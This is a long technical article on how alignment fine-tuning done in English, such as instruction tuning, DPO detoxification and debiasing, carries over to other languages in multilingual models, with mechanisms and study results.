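# How alignment trained in English spreads to other languages, and why this makes language-specific alignment hard

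## English-only fine-tuning and the puzzle of its wider effect

A multilingual language model is one neural network that reads and writes many languages with a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train it first on a very large body of text in many languages, then on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, most of them in English. Much of what the model learns from the English examples also appears when people write to it in other languages, such as French or Korean. Researchers call this effect cross-lingual transfer. It saves developers the cost of collecting examples in every language, but it also makes it harder to have one model give different opinions, cultural answers or manners in different languages, because a change meant for one language may affect the others.

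### From web text to an assistant

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most of the text comes from the open web, so a model can learn dozens of languages without anyone planning it. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, point out that this is an odd way to learn languages. A person connects "apple" with "manzana" because both words refer to the same fruit, whereas a model has only the statistics of the text. Outsiders rarely know how much translated material the developers included.

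A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, on a set of about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt in another set of 33,000. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that gives any answer a single score. They then trained the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its supervised version. The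 result was InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the pretrained GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the reward model. It works on pairs of answers to the same prompt and minimises this loss:

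$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\log R(y_w)-\beta\log R(y_l)\big),\qquad R(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y_w* is the answer people preferred, *y_l* is the answer they rejected, and 𝔼 averages over the dataset of such triples. *R*(*y*) is the ratio of two probabilities of answer *y* given prompt *x*. The numerator, π_θ(*y* | *x*), comes from the model being trained, which has weights θ. The denominator, π_ref(*y* | *x*), comes from a frozen reference copy, normally the model before this training. The positive number β sets how strongly the training penalizes departures from the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

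Before the first update the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Each update raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, with larger steps for pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The formula follows algebraically from the RLHF objective. For any reward, there is a known formula for the best model under the drift penalty. Solving it for the reward gives β times the log ratio above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This term cancels because the usual statistical model of human choice depends only on the difference between two rewards.

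If the pairs are English, every probability in this loss is the probability of an English text, so the loss has no term for how the model responds to a Spanish prompt.

To save memory, developers often train a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weight matrices frozen and adds to them the product of two much smaller trainable matrices (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). The adapter acts on prompts in every language, just as fully retrained weights do, so training in English can also change how the model responds in Spanish. This isn't guaranteed, because Spanish text might pass through the same matrices along quite different directions.

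### What the InstructGPT team reported

The discussion started with a few sentences in a long paper by Ouyang and colleagues. They wrote that "InstructGPT shows ability to follow instructions in non-English languages", which they found interesting because those languages made up a tiny minority of the fine-tuning data. In the introduction, they suggested that the models "are able to generalize the notion of 'following instructions.'"

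The full version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that an automatic classifier labelled around 96% of some 110,000 data points as English, but that the true share might be 99% or more because the classifier makes mistakes. The non-English remainder, at most about 4,400 items and perhaps fewer than 1,100, covered at least 20 languages.

The evidence was anecdotal. In one example, the prompt asks in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. GPT-3 could do these tasks too, but it needed more careful prompting. The team chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour but did not select the outputs, and they did not count how often the behaviour occurred. They also noticed that InstructGPT often replied in English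 to instructions in other languages.

InstructGPT's few thousand non-English examples probably helped it follow instructions in other languages, but the effect does not depend on them. In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), replacing just 40 English training examples with multilingual ones significantly improved instruction-following in the languages added, and even in languages absent from the tuning set. The same experiments found that tuning in a single language carried over to others even without those examples. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) cites work by Chirkova and Nikoulina showing that strong multilingual behaviour can emerge with no non-English supervision.

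The effect persists in newer models and methods. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on English questions only. With its extended reasoning mode switched off, the model's average score rose from 37.4 to 59.3 on Korean benchmarks and from 55.5 to 66.5 on Japanese ones. It also frequently wrote English in response to Korean and Japanese problems, as the InstructGPT team had seen with their model four years earlier. The training language doesn't have to be English for the gains to spread. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, training on French raised French scores by 25.6 percentage points, and training on Spanish alone raised them by nearly as much (within one point). Transfer to Swahili and Telugu was weaker.

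### Does it need an explanation?

Jan Leike, one of the two team leads on the InstructGPT paper, later wrote about the finding on Twitter, saying "We still don't know why" and wishing someone would figure it out.

Some readers did not see why this was puzzling. They replied that the model could already read and write German, since it could translate. It would more naturally learn to follow instructions in general than to learn the strange rule of following them only in English, which no training example favoured. On this view, a model competent in German follows German instructions through ordinary generalisation, and the only real question is how it became a competent translator.

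The transfer from English to other languages still needs explaining, because the network receives a German instruction as a different sequence of tokens from its English counterpart. There are surely encodings in which a model would not follow instructions at all, so it is unclear why training on one encoding should carry over to another. People can also expect the transfer without understanding it, just as they expected lightning to start fires long before anyone could explain how.

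Two bodies of evidence support the rejoinder, at least in showing that transfer is not automatic. Chua and colleagues tested whether a model that can translate can also use in one language what it learned in another, and found that this does not follow. The models they examined translated into English nearly as well as dedicated translation systems. The researchers then fine-tuned models on English documents about Harry Potter and, separately, on biographies of invented authors. The models' answers improved in English, but their answers to the same questions in French, German, Spanish and Italian lagged behind.

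*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (Gaber, Dolev et al., 2026) isolated the effect of encoding by pretraining models on two copies of English. The copies were identical except that each token had a different identity number in each, so they had no vocabulary in common. The researchers planted invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, a controlled number of times in each copy. They then measured how much one exposure to a fact in the other copy helped the model learn it, as a percentage of the effect of one exposure in the same copy. The other copy gave no benefit distinguishable from noise, scoring −2.6% in a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% in one with 7 billion. English paired with Arabic scored 0.9% in the smaller model. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of its embedding,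 the vector that represents a token inside the network, the score rose to 82.7%.

So a new encoding can block transfer by itself. But these experiments concern facts, such as what Cultramive sells, which the model must learn from somewhere. The InstructGPT observation concerns a habit of answering a question instead of extending it, and the model might already have that tendency before tuning. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to think so. Models trained on answers alone, without the instructions, still followed instructions. Models trained on a narrow set of instructions, such as requests for poetry, would also write out a recipe. The paper's interpretation is that pretraining already supplies a mapping from instructions to responses, and that tuning merely reveals it. If that mapping exists for German as well as for English,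 a modest amount of tuning in English might bring out both. This extension to other languages is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why tuning in English would affect the German mapping.

A better question than Leike's is why fine-tuning in English transfers some things to other languages easily and others badly.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The literature on this question uses "alignment" in two senses, and *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024) calls the term overloaded. People who train chatbots use it to describe behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wanted models that act in accordance with their users' intentions. For many researchers on multilingual models, the word has a geometric sense. A network turns each sentence into vectors, and two languages are "aligned" if sentences with the same meaning get similar vectors. "Representation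 similarity" is the clearer name for this sense, which is the one used in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026).

Hämmerl and colleagues distinguish weak and strong similarity between a model's representations of different languages. Under weak similarity, an English sentence is closer to its German translation than to any other German sentence. Under strong similarity, it is also closer to that translation than to any other *English* sentence, so meaning outweighs language. They doubt that a model can reach strong similarity without losing useful information about the language itself.

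Representation similarity only roughly predicts whether behaviour transfers. According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), vector-based measures often correlate only loosely with performance on practical tasks, especially when the model has to generate text.

### One disposition or several

Suppose a model gives the same opinion on a carbon tax in English and in Italian. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) sets out two hypotheses for this match. The model may have a single opinion that it expresses in every language, or a separate opinion in each language that matches the others. Separate opinions could match by chance, because the training texts in both languages favour similar views, or because of something the developers did afterwards. Both hypotheses also extend to refusals, politeness or any other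 disposition.

A model can give the same answer in two languages without drawing on one stored fact. *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) tested for shared storage by editing models' weights so that they gave a chosen false answer to a question in one language, then asking the question in another. If both languages draw on one stored fact, the false answer should appear in both. For pairs of languages in different scripts, when the multilingual model BLOOM had a fact right in one language, it had it right in the other 36% of the time on average. The planted error carried over only 8.4% of the time. Such edits may miss part of what the languages share, so 8.4% could be somewhat low, but the gap is wide. The likely reason, according to *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs* (2024), is that for distant languages the training data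 contained the same fact twice, once in each language.

Different answers in different languages are not decisive evidence either. *Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) had models play simple games against themselves, with each side reading the game in a different language. Gemma, a small open model from Google, played noughts and crosses worst when it read the game in German. Having it reason in English, while still reading the game in German, closed 89% of the gap to its best language. The model already had much of the skill but did not use it when reasoning in German.

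Changing a disposition through training in one language and then checking the others can distinguish the two hypotheses. A shared disposition should change in every language, while separate ones should change only in the language used for training. Weeber and colleagues ran this kind of test by fine-tuning two models on English party manifestos and then questioning them in four other languages. Intermediate cases are also possible. A disposition could be common to English and Spanish but barely reach Telugu, or the languages could share one disposition and keep another separate.

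## How an update learned from English changes answers in other languages

Toxic text is convenient for studying transfer because software can score it in many languages. There was some reason to expect little transfer, since earlier studies had found that training models in English to refuse malicious requests carries over poorly to many languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained models to avoid toxic text using only English examples and measured the result in 17 languages. They then searched one of the models for the neurons involved.

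### Less toxic text in 17 languages

Li and colleagues ran DPO on six pretrained models, using 24,576 English prompts from earlier work on English models. Each prompt had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, with the non-toxic one as the preferred answer. They then tested each model on RTP-LX, a collection of around 1,000 prompts meant to provoke toxic text. Professional translators produced many of the non-English versions, and writers composed others to draw out toxicity specific to one culture.

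For every prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens each. Perspective API, an automatic classifier, gave each continuation a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The main measure was the probability that at least one of the 25 would score above 0.5, so a single bad continuation counted against the model. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, this probability fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the 17 languages. The other models improved as well:

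| Model | Parameters | Weights trained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | all | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | all | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | adapters only | 49.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | adapters only | 55.5% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | adapters only | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | adapters only | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the team trained them with QLoRA, which attaches LoRA adapters to a compressed copy of the model and trains less than 2% of the parameters. When the team trained the smaller BLOOM model both fully and with adapters for the same number of steps, the adapter version stayed more toxic. Size may still matter, since the team did not fully retrain any of the larger models. The results also varied between languages, which the averages don't show, and the training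 made the models somewhat less fluent.

### Thirty-six neurons

To explain the result, Li and colleagues looked at the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block found in every layer of these models. It reads a vector *x*, the model's running representation of the text at one position, and adds a new vector to it. That new vector is a sum over the block's neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_j a_j\,v_j,\qquad a_j=\phi(k_j\cdot x)$$

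Each neuron *j* has a key vector *k_j* and a value vector *v_j*. The inner product *k_j* · *x* is large when *x* points in much the same direction as the key. The function φ, applied to this product, turns negative numbers into zero or close to zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. Its output *a_j* is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of the value vector the neuron adds. The key therefore detects a pattern, and the value is what the neuron contributes when the pattern is present. Multiplying a value vector by the model's final matrix, which turns vectors into scores for tokens, shows which words the neuron makes more likely.

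mGPT has 24 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 196,608 in all. To find the ones that produce toxic text, the team first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's last-layer vectors and separates toxic English comments from harmless ones. It was right 94.3% of the time on comments held back from training. That is less impressive than it sounds, because about 90% of the comments were harmless and a classifier that called everything harmless would have scored about 90%. The team then took the 100 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and kept those whose neurons were active, on average, while the model continued toxic English prompts. This left 36 neurons.

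Many of the 36 promote words in several languages, although the team used only English to find them. One raises the scores of "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud", along with the German "Politiker" and the beginning of the Russian word for propaganda. More than a dozen have no theme that the researchers could name, and a few promote almost nothing but word fragments or capital letters.

Intervening on these neurons gives better evidence. Subtracting a fixed amount from the activations of all 36 while the original model ran, without retraining, reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons related to sex turned harmless openings such as "I want to" into obscene sentences in English, Chinese, French and Spanish. The 36 neurons are fewer than one in 5,000 of the model's neurons, but they had a large effect on toxic text in every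 language tested.

Finally, Li and colleagues compared activations before and after DPO. Before training, the 36 neurons were active on toxic prompts in many languages. Afterwards, their average activation was lower in every language, although the training data was only in English. The researchers concluded that English detoxification carries over because it suppresses neurons that the languages share.

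That conclusion is probably too strong. Suppressing the 36 neurons is enough to reduce toxicity, but DPO might achieve most of its effect in some other way. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in English on four models, not including mGPT. They copied the toxic neurons' activations from the DPO-trained version of each model into the untrained version. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the improvement, depending on the model. It should have reproduced most of it if DPO worked mainly by suppressing those neurons. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of these shifts moved the output away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity. An explanation of transfer to other languages therefore has to cover many neurons that nobody would label toxic.

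### Why the change spreads

Such an explanation is available, and it needs only the inner product. Write *z* = *k* · *x* for a neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into φ. Suppose training pushes *z* down on an English input *x*_en. The gradient of *z* with respect to the key *k* is *x*_en itself, so the training step subtracts some positive multiple *c* of *x*_en from the key. The effect on an input *x_L* in another language is then:

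$$\Delta k=-c\,x_{\text{en}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Delta z_L=\Delta k\cdot x_L=-c\,(x_{\text{en}}\cdot x_L)$$

If every input is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), the English input's inner product with itself is 1, so the pre-activation for English falls by *c*. For any other language, it falls by *c* times the similarity between that language's vector and the English one. So if the pre-activation falls by 2.0 in English, it falls by 1.8 in a language whose vector for the same sentence has similarity 0.9, and by 0.8 in a language with similarity 0.4. It does not change in a language whose vector is at right angles to the English one.

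The function φ can widen the gap between languages. Suppose the step lowers the pre-activation from 1.5 in all three languages to −0.5 in English, −0.3 in the similar language and 0.7 in the distant one. The neuron is now almost inactive in the first two, but in the third it still adds its value vector at roughly half the original strength.

This illustration is simplified to one neuron, one example and one step. Real inputs differ in length as well as direction, and training uses thousands of examples. The optimiser that Li and colleagues used for mGPT also rescales each coordinate of a step, so the key does not move exactly along *x*_en. But the argument applies to any weight matrix in the network, not just to the keys of the 36 neurons. The gradient from a single input vector is the product of that vector and an error signal, so the change in the matrix's output for another input contains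 the same inner product. The small, scattered shifts that Yang and colleagues found in English could therefore spread to other languages in the same way as the suppression of a few toxic neurons.

The illustration also treats *x_L* as fixed, but training changes all the layers together, so the inputs to later layers change too. Some evidence suggests that this may not matter much. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) measured how often a sentence's vector in Llama 3 was closer to its translation's vector than to those of other sentences. Averaged over languages and layers, the figure was 39.1% before fine-tuning on a language-understanding task and 39.4% afterwards. They did not study DPO, but ordinary fine-tuning seems to leave the model's vectors for different languages about as similar as before.

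Gaber and colleagues found that facts did not transfer between two copies of English until matching tokens had overlapping vectors, which is consistent with the derivation.

Similarity between languages also makes it difficult to change English alone. An update that lowers the English pre-activation without changing that of a language at similarity 0.9 can use only the part of *x*_en perpendicular to *x_L*. That part has length √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44, so lowering English by 2.0 requires a change in the key about 2.3 times as large as the ordinary one. For a language at similarity 0.4, the factor is only 1.1. The ordinary English-only loss does not reward the larger change, and a developer who wanted to change only English would have to protect dozens of languages at once.

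### Predicting which languages will follow

If transfer depends on similarity to English, the languages that the model represents most similarly to English should lose the most toxicity. Li and colleagues tested this with sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic prompts, each available in every language, and computed a vector for each version at every layer of mGPT. For each non-English prompt, they found the nearest English vector and counted a success if it came from the English version of the same prompt. They averaged the success rate over the layers.

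Languages with higher retrieval accuracy tended to have larger percentage falls in toxicity (*r* = 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Toxicity here is the expected score of the worst of the 25 continuations. The correlations in three other models were 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78. Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch had the highest retrieval accuracy in mGPT and the largest reductions in toxicity, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest.

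This is decent evidence for a simple predictor, but it comes from at most 17 data points per model, and a correlation of 0.73 leaves almost half of the variation between languages unexplained. The four languages that improved least also had the least text in mGPT's pretraining. Scarce text could make a language's vectors less like the English ones and, separately, hinder transfer by making the model worse at that language.

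Retrieval accuracy also measures the inner product only indirectly. It depends on ranking, so a language could score 100% even if every translation had a similarity of only 0.4, as long as every wrong sentence scored lower. A more direct test would compare the inner products with the fall in each neuron's activation in each language.

### Concepts in common, with English nearest

The account assumes that a sentence and its translation produce similar vectors in the layers where the relevant computation happens. Researchers had evidence for this before the detoxification study. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, examined Llama 2, a family of Meta models whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, which converts a vector from a middle layer into token probabilities as though the model had stopped there.

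One prompt has the model translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese. For translation prompts like this, the lens showed nothing recognisable in the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70 it gave the English word, here "flower", a higher probability than the Chinese word, and the Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues suggested that each middle-layer vector represents a concept, and that the English word for the concept happens to lie nearest because the model saw so much English in training. They preferred this explanation to the idea that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. Most of each vector pointed in directions that had little bearing on the next word and that the logit lens cannot detect. The tasks were very simple, with one-word answers, so they show little about how a model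 handles a political argument or an insult.

In 2025, Anthropic investigated whether its Claude models process each language separately or have a common core, and found concepts shared across English, French and Chinese. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in each language and traced how its features, internal patterns that respond to a recognisable idea, influenced one another. The same features for smallness and for opposites were central to producing the answer in all three languages, while other features represented the language to write in.

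The researchers then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model produced a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. This resembles English detoxification, since a change derived from English took effect in French and Chinese. But the replacement features had to be set to about six times their normal strength, so they probably capture only part of the mechanism. English also still had an advantage, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English output words than to words in other languages.

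Languages can share features inside a model even when none of them is English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on five languages, varying the share of English from 20% to 90%. In the 12-layer models, features near the input and output mostly responded to one language, while features in the middle layers responded to several. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern. A four-layer version did not, so sharing seems to arise when a sufficiently deep network learns several languages. English's position as the nearest language more likely reflects its share of the training text. If so, training in French could spread in a similar way, and a model trained on a different mix of languages might have a different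 nearest language.

Most of this work describes a model's vectors, but Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested whether a model can use a vector from one language while working in another. They took reading-comprehension questions that a 34-layer Gemma 3 model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. While the model processed the version it got wrong, they replaced a single vector, at the last token of the prompt, with the corresponding vector from the version it got right.

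Replacing the vector at layer 16 gave 22% accuracy, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Replacing it at layer 17 gave 71%. Using vectors from a different question never gave better accuracy than guessing, so the improvement came from the content of the question. This means that by layer 17 the vector carried the answer in a form the model could use in either language.

In experiments with translation prompts, inserting a vector from a prompt that asked for English output switched the model's output to English at layers 15 and 16, even if the vector came from an unrelated sentence. The content became transferable one layer later, before a particular non-English output language was determined at around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same order in a Llama and a Qwen model. This order fits the earlier picture of concepts that lie close to English.

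Model families differ widely in how many features they share across languages. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five models the same mathematics problems in six languages and measured the share of active features that pairs of languages had in common. The share was 87–96% in Gemma 3 and only 4–6% in Llama 3.2. In two Qwen models, it rose from 11–15% in the earlier layers they examined to 50–62% in the later ones. The study kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages, so these differences do not simply reflect failures in the weaker languages.

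The Llama figure seems to conflict with the account, because English detoxification worked quite well in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Bogdanov and Huang tested a different model. Two vectors can also have a large inner product without activating the same features, since a separate tool has to learn those features. The tool learned from less data for Llama than for any of the other four models, which may explain some of the gap.

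### When greater similarity does not help

Making languages more similar inside a model often doesn't increase transfer, although we would expect it to if similarity carries the effects of training from English to other languages. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports a direct attempt with XLM-R, an encoder model, which turns text into vectors for tasks such as classification and does not write answers. The researchers trained it on translated sentences so that matching sentences or words would get closer vectors. They did this separately for German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh and Korean–Kazakh. They then trained each version on English examples of two tasks, labelling parts of speech and sorting sentences by topic, and tested it in nine other languages.

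The languages' representations generally moved closer together in the middle of the network, but accuracy changed little when training on the tasks in English could change the whole model. Accuracy at identifying parts of speech ended between 3 percentage points below and 4 points above the original model's 72%, and accuracy at identifying topics ended between 4 points below and 1 point above the original 88%.

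To see why, the team compared the gradient for bringing translations together with the gradient for each task. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights alters the loss fastest. For parts of speech, the two gradients were often nearly at right angles and sometimes conflicted, so a step that makes translations more similar may not help with the task. The gradients agreed more often for topics, probably because a topic is a property of the whole sentence and changes less in translation than the grammar of individual words.

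The results differed when the researchers froze the encoder and trained only a small classifier on top of it. Topic accuracy, which started at 72%, rose by 10 to 15 points in every version whose training had brought whole sentences together, but fell by 6 to 20 points in versions trained only to match words. Similarity between whole sentences therefore helped a lot in the setting closest to the derivation, where the input vectors stay fixed while training changes the weights applied to them.

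Results from models that generate text are slightly more favourable. In Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, Liu and Niehues found that retrieval accuracy in the middle layers correlated with transfer on a slot-filling task, in which the model picks out details such as times and places from a request. They then alternated the task training with training that made the representations of translations more similar in a middle layer. For Llama 3, average retrieval accuracy rose from 39.4% to 73.2%, but the score on languages without task examples rose only from 60.2 to 61.7 out of 100. For Qwen 2.5, the score rose by a similar amount, from 53.5 to 55.3, even though average retrieval accuracy did not rise, so greater similarity may not be why the extra training helped.

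A high similarity score between languages can miss important differences. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma 2's internal representations of English phrases and their translations. In the middle layers, most of the nine other languages had a similarity to English above 0.8. But the model answered 53.7% of a set of science questions correctly in English and only about 26% in Marathi and Malayalam. Features also responded up to 26% less strongly in the five languages with less training text than in the four with more. The usual similarity score, the cosine, compares the directions of two vectors but not their lengths. It can also be high because the vectors for all sentences share something unrelated to meaning.

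These findings weaken one part of the account but not its main step. The derivation gives how far an English update shifts a neuron's activation on a given input in another language, but it does not guarantee that the neuron has the same function there. Lowering a neuron's activation on Hindi prompts reduces toxic Hindi only if that neuron was helping to produce it. Bringing the representations of all sentences closer together can also spread an update to inputs it should not affect, since the formula also applies to harmless sentences that resemble the toxic English ones.

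The encoder study tested one model with one kind of similarity training and did not cover toxicity or DPO, so it does not contradict Li and colleagues' finding that languages already similar to English gained more. But it is evidence against assuming that developers can increase transfer by making a model represent languages more similarly. Retrieval accuracy roughly predicts which languages an English update will reach, but raising it may not make the update spread further.

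## Which languages gain from English detoxification, and what they lose

English detoxification makes models less toxic in many languages, but a toxicity score doesn't measure how well a model still writes in them. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, measured both. They trained models only on English examples, some meant to reduce toxicity and others to reduce social stereotypes, and tested the models in 19 other languages. Whenever toxicity or bias fell in those languages, the models got worse on at least one measure of writing quality.

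### Seven models and four datasets

The researchers first checked the language consistency of seven instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, meaning the share of continuations written wholly in the language of the prompt. They gave each model up to 1,000 harmless sentences per language, such as "The door was already open", and used software to identify the language of the continuations. They dropped three models whose consistency was too low. Averaged over the non-English languages, Llama 3 stayed in the prompt's language 15.1% of the time, Mistral 30.5% and the smaller Gemma 2 model 54.4%. The remaining four (Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Llama 3.1 and the larger Gemma 2) scored between 72.3% and 82.7%, so they also switched languages fairly often even before detoxification training.

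Earlier instruction tuning may be part of the cause. Llama 3 scored 58.7% before instruction tuning and 15.1% after it. Llama 3.1, which Meta tuned on instructions in eight languages, rose from 39.7% to 80.8%.

Two of the four English datasets target bias. Panda has about 95,000 sentences rewritten to change the gender, race or age of the people in them, for example from "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". Through SFT, the models learned to reproduce the rewritten sentences. BiasDPO, used for DPO, has 1,100 prompts, each with an unbiased and a biased answer. The other two datasets target toxicity. For SFT, the team took 95,000 inoffensive comments from Jigsaw, and for DPO they used DetoxDPO, the same 25,000 or so pairs that Li and colleagues used. As a control, they also ran SFT on only the preferred answers from each DPO dataset. All the training used adapters.

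### Less bias, by the measure of American stereotypes

Two of the bias tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, use pairs of nearly identical sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The bias score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher probability, so 50 is ideal. Outside English, the four models started at 58 to 62 on CrowS-Pairs and 52 to 57 on StereoSet.

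The third test, MBBQ, consists of multiple-choice questions in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. Some don't give enough information to answer, and the score for these is the share of answers that follow the stereotype minus the share that go against it. If a model picks the stereotyped person 15 times in 100, the other person 5 times, and "can't tell" the remaining 80 times, its score is 0.10.

SFT on Panda reduced bias on all three tests in nearly every case. DPO on BiasDPO did so consistently only for the two Aya models, and SFT on BiasDPO's preferred answers didn't work. BiasDPO is far smaller than Panda, and Neplenbroek and colleagues suspect that a larger version would have done better.

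The kinds of bias that training reduced only partly matched those its data addressed. In Llama 3.1, training on Panda reduced gender bias in all six StereoSet languages, including English. Bias about professions followed a similar pattern, although Panda does not address it, perhaps because many stereotypes about jobs are also about gender. Racial bias, which Panda does address, fell in Korean and Turkish but not in French or German. Religious bias, which Panda does not address, fell only in English and Spanish. On MBBQ, English improved only on age and gender bias, while the other languages also improved on most other types. Llama 3.1's initial bias score was 0.085 in those languages and 0.038 in English, so they had more room to improve.

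A model can score closer to 50 without being fairer. One that understood no Maltese would choose between the sentences at random and score about 50. Training on Panda also sharply reduced accuracy on general exam questions, so some of the apparent improvement could come from lost ability. MBBQ guards against this by counting only questions that the model can answer when ordinary first names replace the social groups. Bias also fell on MBBQ, which suggests that the improvement was at least partly real.

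A bigger limitation is that CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet target stereotypes common in the United States, and most versions in other languages are translations. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from CrowS-Pairs. The English sentences describe a successful marijuana entrepreneur named Greg or Cynthia. The German version omits the marijuana and describes a successful entrepreneur named Gregor or Magdalena, which is arguably a different stereotype.

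A better score in Italian therefore mainly shows that a model has a weaker preference for American stereotypes when it reads Italian. It can't show whether the model has become less prejudiced about, say, Roma people or southern Italians. On CrowS-Pairs, the four models were more biased in English, where they scored 64 to 68, than in other languages. A test that mostly measures American prejudices would produce this gap, but so would weaker ability in the other languages.

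The tests also give conflicting results. Of the original seven models, Aya 23 had the least bias on StereoSet and the most on MBBQ's unanswerable questions. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) see a similar problem in toxicity research. They call for tests that go beyond translated English prompts and check whether a model keeps legitimate dialect and cultural expression.

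Transfer can be improved, at least on the translated tests. Peng and colleagues used English text to find directions in Aya Expanse's final vectors that encode attributes such as gender, then removed them. This did not help in Dutch, where the distance from the ideal score of 50 rose from 16.1 to 16.7. They then trained a small network on translated TED talks to map sentences with the same meaning in four languages to nearby points, and removed the directions in that shared space. The distance in Dutch fell to 5.8. However, the samples had only 40 sentence pairs each, and comparing the probabilities of ready-made sentences does not test whether the altered model can still write good Dutch.

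### Only DPO reduced toxicity

For toxicity, the team used the RTP-LX prompts and Perspective API, as Li and colleagues had. Their measure was expected maximum toxicity (EMT):

$$\text{EMT}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\,t_{ij}$$

Here *N* is the number of prompts and *t_ij* is the toxicity score of continuation *j* of prompt *i*, so only the worst of the 25 continuations counts. These are the averages over 16 non-English languages, counting only continuations in the language of the prompt:

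| Model | Before | SFT on Jigsaw | SFT on DetoxDPO's preferred answers | DPO on DetoxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.576 | 0.318 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.535 | 0.534 | 0.284 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.559 | 0.571 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.539 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.341 |

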